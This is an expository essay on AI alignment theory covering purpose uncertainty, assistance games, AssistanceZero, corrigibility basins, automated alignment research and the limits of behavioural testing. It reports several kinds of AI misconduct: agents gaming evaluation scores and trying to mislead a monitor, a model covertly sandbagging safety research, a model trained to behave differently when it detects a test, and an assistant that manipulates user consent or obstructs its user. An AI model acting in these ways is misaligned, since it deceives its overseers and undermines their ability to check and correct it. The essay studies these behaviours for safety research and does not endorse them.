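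### Three senses of "intended"

The phrase "intended purpose" has at least three meanings. Suppose an owner tells a robot to get rid of the old papers in the study, where there are newspapers and a box of letters. The owner asked for all the papers to go but meant only the newspapers, having forgotten about the letters. On reflection, they would also want to keep the newspaper from the day their daughter was born.

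| Sense | What convergence would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner asked | the robot's reading of the words approaches their ordinary meaning | the robot shreds the letters |
| What the owner meant | its estimate approaches what the owner had in mind | the owner may have had nothing in mind about the letters |
| What the owner would endorse on reflection | its estimate approaches what the owner would conclude with more thought and information | nobody observes that conclusion, and there may be several |

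The gap between what designers ask for and what they mean can widen over time. In one of Spizzirri's examples, designers train an assistant to get users' consent before it does anything important. Users later grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets the approval the designers asked for, but the designers meant consent free of manipulation.

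What the owner meant is the easiest of the three to check, because the owner can confirm or correct the robot's guess. But θ* assigns a value to every possible state, including many that the owner has never thought about. Asking the owner about those states may create an answer instead of revealing one. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die.

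Reflection could fill in the missing cases, but different starting points or arguments might lead the same person to different conclusions. The robot's estimate can converge only if the owner's reflection would also converge.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing private purposes with public standards for the machine's role. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which includes learning what its user wants, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to harm others. People can state these standards, argue about them and judge whether an answer meets them. This gives the machine something more definite to converge to, though people would have to agree on the standards first.

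### Guarantees for several purposes or a moving one

If there is no single θ*, a guarantee can refer to a set of acceptable purposes. For beliefs, it would say that the total probability of all purposes outside the set tends to 0, and the machine would not have to settle on one inside it. For behaviour, Carroll and colleagues suggest a condition called unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if

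V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in the set,

where V_θ is the expected total reward as measured by θ. Among the policies that pass, the machine should choose one that can't be improved for any purpose without making it worse for another.

Suppose each of the three friends would rather eat any of the dinners than go hungry. All three dinners then pass both tests, so the guarantee ensures that the robot cooks one of them but doesn't determine which. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that passes, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory.

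A machine that must satisfy every purpose in a set has fewer actions available as the set grows. If each purpose independently allowed 90% of possible actions, a set of 50 would allow only about 0.5%. Real purposes overlap much more than this, but a single unusual one can still rule out an action. Using inaction as the baseline also protects the status quo. Kanwal and Tran warn that this baseline is a poor guide when a person's present course involves addiction or violence.

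A guarantee for a moving target would limit the machine's error in tracking it. Suppose a want is a number that drifts by v each day, and the machine observes it once a day with a typical error of 1. If the machine averages the last n days, the error from noise is about 1/√n, and the average lags behind the current value by about vn/2. With v = 0.001, the total error is smallest at n = 100, where it is about 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Observing for longer doesn't reduce this error, because old observations go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. If the drift were a thousand times slower, the error would fall to 0.015.

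A household robot could plausibly achieve this with an owner whose tastes change slowly. For larger changes in what people value, a tracking guarantee would also need a limit on the machine's influence, such as Kanwal and Tran's budget. Otherwise, a machine able to persuade its owner never to change their mind could reduce the drift to zero and so make its estimate very accurate.

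## Whether the machines actually built fit the theorems

The last of the seven premises is that developers build the same machine that the theorems describe. Every guarantee so far applies to a machine that follows a stated rule. The rule may be to average rewards over its posterior, to cut an ellipsoid after each mistake, or to learn a menu round by round, as the efficient algorithms of 2026 do. Today's language models follow no such rule. Developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes down how the resulting network makes its choices.

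### How language models learn what people want

The network first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and then to imitate sample answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first network so that its answers score higher. Some developers also write down principles, such as honesty, and have a language model compare answers by those principles.

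The reward model usually relies on the Boltzmann formula. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, it scores A higher by ln(7/3), or 0.85, whether everybody slightly prefers A or 70% of people need A and 30% need B. A reward model with one score per answer can't represent the difference, and reinforcement learning pushes the network towards A for everyone. A machine that kept probabilities over purposes could consider both explanations and learn which kind of user it was serving.

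Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, point out that training on human feedback also discourages questions, because raters usually judge one reply at a time. In the earlier example of an office that might want coffee or tea, guessing was worth 6 on average and asking first was worth 10. But a rater who sees only the question doesn't see the correct order it would have led to. If raters score the question at 5, training favours guessing.

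Developers can counteract this by scoring whole conversations, or by writing a principle that the model should ask when a request is ambiguous. The model then learns when asking scores well, which may differ from when the answer to its question would be useful.

Some uncertainty about what people want remains after training. A network has to infer what a writer is trying to do in order to predict text well, and a language model revises its reading of a request during a conversation. It can use the next message to work out whether a user wants a summary or a critique, for example. But its weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the way it weighs honesty against comfort doesn't change until developers release a new version. In that respect it resembles the conventional machine with a fixed objective.

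### Why a network's aims may differ from those trained for

Developers train a network by scoring its behaviour on the training examples. Suppose they train a robot to take dirty cups to the kitchen, and in every training flat the kitchen is the only room with a tiled floor. A robot that heads for the kitchen and a robot that heads for the tiles get the same reward on every run. In a flat with a tiled bathroom, the second robot takes the cups to the bathroom.

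The developers can't tell which aim explains the machine's behaviour, just as the machine earlier couldn't tell which reward function explained a person's. Even a perfect reward function wouldn't help them, because both robots get the maximum reward under it. A trained machine can therefore go wrong in two ways. The reward used in training may differ from the intended purpose, and the network may pursue something other than that reward. The theorems about learned rewards cover only the first problem.

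Training can also fail to find a good policy even when one exists, as Laidlaw and colleagues discovered when they tried to train an assistant for a large assistance game.

### An assistance game with 10^400 goals

In this assistance game, a person and an assistant build a house together in Minecraft. The unknown θ is the plan of the house, which only the person can see. There are about 10^400 possible plans, while earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

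If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points. It should therefore build only when p is above one half. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong, so PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned little except that building loses points. The trained assistant built almost none of the house. The reward was exactly right for the game, and much better policies existed, but the training didn't reach them.

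Changes to the reward raised the assistant's share of the house to about 7%. One of these changes rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. The paper warns that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates guessing the plan from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level:

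1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It outputs probabilities for the type of block at each location and for the person's next action, an estimate of future reward, and a first suggestion of what to do.
2. The assistant simulates many sequences of actions. It draws the person's replies from the predictions, and averages the reward over its probabilities for the blocks.
3. It favours the actions that the simulations explored most.
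4. After each batch of games, training moves the network's suggestions towards the results of the simulations, and its predictions towards the true plan and the person's real actions.

This is much closer to the machine in the theorems, since it keeps explicit probabilities over purposes and uses them to plan its actions. Because it can't store a probability for each of 10^400 building plans, the network outputs ten probabilities, one for each type of block, at each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate the average reward for placing a block, because that reward depends only on what belongs in that location.

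The assistant also needs a model of the human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two of them maximised reward, one roughly like a Boltzmann chooser. These two predicted people's actions badly and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with them did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players.

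In simulations with one of these better models, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, as in the second stage of a language model's training, built only 3%.

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were impressed that after they corrected a mistake by removing one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove the others itself. The study didn't include an assistant trained on human comparisons, partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the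 left.

These are good results, but the paper offers no proof that the assistant's probabilities converge to the right plan, or that its losses stay within a limit. The network only approximates Bayes' rule, and it learned to do so from simulated people and a particular collection of houses. Nothing guarantees that the approximation holds for a person who builds in an unusual way or wants an unusual house. The game also satisfies premises that ordinary life doesn't. There is one plan, it never changes, and anyone can remove a wrong block.

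Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would serve as θ. One language model would play the user, and another, which could read the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking questions and gain little by fooling the simulated user. But the plan relies on the simulated user resembling real ones, and the judge could make mistakes that the assistant would learn to exploit.

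### Whether a nearly right machine corrects itself

Even if no proof covers a trained network, it might be enough for the network to start out roughly right. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that a sufficiently corrigible machine, one that helps people notice and correct its mistakes, will tend to become more corrigible over time. Researchers call the set of starting points from which a machine improves this way a basin of attraction.

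The argument has three requirements:

- Willingness to revise its aims. A machine that judges every proposed change by its present aims will usually refuse, as the coffee robot would. It has to regard its present aims as a possibly mistaken version of the right ones, and to keep doing so after many revisions.
- Care for what people want. The machine has to revise its aims towards what people would endorse if they were well informed. A capable machine will probably know that people want this, but it also has to act on that knowledge.
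- Net progress at each step. Revisions have to bring the machine closer to the intended purpose on balance. This is a difficult research project, which involves both the study of human values and the engineering of AI.

An assistance game meets the second requirement by design, because the machine's payoff is the person's reward. It meets part of the first by design, since the machine revises its estimate of θ, but the problem of fully updated deference shows that the machine can stop being open to correction too early. A trained network has to learn to meet both requirements through training, which leaves its aims uncertain.

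A simple equation illustrates the third requirement. Let error(n) be the distance between the machine's aims and the intended ones after n rounds of revision, and suppose that

error(n+1) = k·error(n) + b.

Here k is the factor by which each round multiplies the existing error, and b is the new error that each round introduces. With k = 0.5 and b = 0.02, a machine that starts with an error of 0.5 has an error of 0.27 after one round and 0.054 after five, and its error settles at b/(1 − k), or 0.04. With k = 1.1 and the same b, a machine that starts with an error of 0.1 reaches 0.58 after ten rounds, and its error keeps growing. These values are illustrative, because nobody knows k or b for any real system, and a single number may be a poor description of how far one set of aims is from another.

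With a constant k, the starting point doesn't affect where the machine ends up. Starting nearly right helps only if machines with larger errors are also worse at correcting them. Suppose k is 0.5 plus the current error. A machine that starts with an error below about 0.456 then settles near 0.044, and one that starts above 0.456 gets steadily worse. The size of the basin depends on how quickly a machine's ability to correct itself declines as its error grows, and that rate is also unknown.

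Even inside the basin, the error settles above zero if b is positive. A small remaining error is harmless only if it is small everywhere, as the two-train example showed.

### AI systems that improve other AI systems

The most direct evidence on the third requirement comes from experiments in which AI agents try to correct the behaviour of other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

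Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each of three to five tests, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares. If there were only two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%. A method that left any test unimproved would score zero.

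*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with 82% for deception. If these tests captured the whole error, k would be about 0.18 for deception and 0.74 for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, but optimising a single test didn't improve results elsewhere. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

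The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favoured the agents. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and the best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning AI method was selected for having the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

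Another experiment comes closer to a machine that corrects its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its best attempt, so the 65% is somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

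A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the detected cheats became a reported method. The monitor was itself based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that this model doesn't recognise.

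### Failures without a test

Agents can work in this way only on failures that somebody already knows how to measure. To improve a machine's aims as a whole, they would also have to judge which problems matter and which research would solve them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this kind of judgement. An AI system wrote proposals for safety research, and ten researchers scored them and discussed their disagreements in pairs. Models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher had preferred.

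On the 92 pairs in the final test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. All the other models scored within that range.

The models' mistakes had some recognisable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

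The human standard is also unreliable. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions. Agreement reached 77% only after the discussions, and only for pairs where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. A model that predicted these preferences perfectly would have learned the taste of ten researchers, which may not match what makes AI systems safer. So the low scores give little support to the assumption that open-ended research by AI systems would make net progress at each step, though they don't prove that AI systems can't do useful research of this kind.

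*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, gives a more practical reason for doubt. The agents' scores often didn't capture the point of the alignment task, and each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read through them often got the wrong impression. People supervising such a chain of revisions could therefore think k is below 1 when it isn't.

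*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. It focuses mainly on the overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research into an estimate of whether the next system is safe. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three safety studies has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All three would miss it in one case in 1,000 if they failed independently, but in one case in 10 if they shared a single blind spot.

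AI systems may also hold back on this kind of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that an OpenAI model did so. A model that quietly does worse on safety research than on other research undermines the third requirement and raises doubts about the second.

These studies make it plausible that AI systems can reduce failures for which good tests exist. But the basin of attraction also requires them to correct errors that nobody has thought to test for, and the evidence on whether they can is thin and mostly discouraging.

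### Whether behaviour can show that a machine has converged

Suppose the training went well and the network now behaves perfectly in every test. Igor Santos-Grueiro examined what follows from this in February 2026. The theorem of Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, has three assumptions:

- The tests cover only a limited set of situations.
- The machine may respond to clues about whether it is in a test.
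- Among the possible machines are two that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in others.

No test of this kind can then distinguish the two machines, because they produce every possible set of test results with the same probability.

In the paper's example, a machine has to cross a grid with lava in it. Blue guardrails mark the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One machine avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when there are many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Both pass all 1,000 tests, and testing them on a million more layouts with guardrails wouldn't reveal the difference.

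The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion. Limited tests of a bridge or a drug also leave room for a hidden difference, and engineers and doctors still learn from them. The theorem is worrying only to the extent that training is likely to produce the second kind of machine. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to deliberately train a small language model to behave well when it saw explicit signs of a test and differently otherwise. That shows such machines can exist, but not how often they arise by accident.

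Designers can reduce the problem by making tests hard to recognise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently a machine can behave in tests and in real use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. I is the information the machine's observations carry about which setting it is in, measured with natural logarithms. If the machine can identify the setting correctly only 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2. If it is right 51% of the time, V is at most 0.02. These limits rule out a machine that behaves well in tests and badly in most real uses. They don't rule out a machine that causes a disaster in one real use out of 10,000, because that requires a V of only 0.0001.

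Behaviour can support a more modest claim. Suppose a machine passes 3,000 tests in a row, the tests are a random sample of real uses, and the machine can't tell it is being tested. Then its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence for a small average loss. But at a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, and the figure no longer applies once people start using the machine for something new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

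It is even harder to tell from outside whether a machine's beliefs have converged, because a machine can behave perfectly for a long time without having learned θ*. Designers would have to look inside the machine, and Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers can't yet show that a particular feature inside a network corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial rule.

This difficulty remains even with AssistanceZero, although it outputs its probabilities for every block and anyone can compare them with the true plan. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant without its planning step, so that it acted on the network's first suggestion and didn't use those probabilities, and it did just as well. So even if the assistant's stated beliefs about the purpose are correct, that doesn't prove that its actions depend on them.
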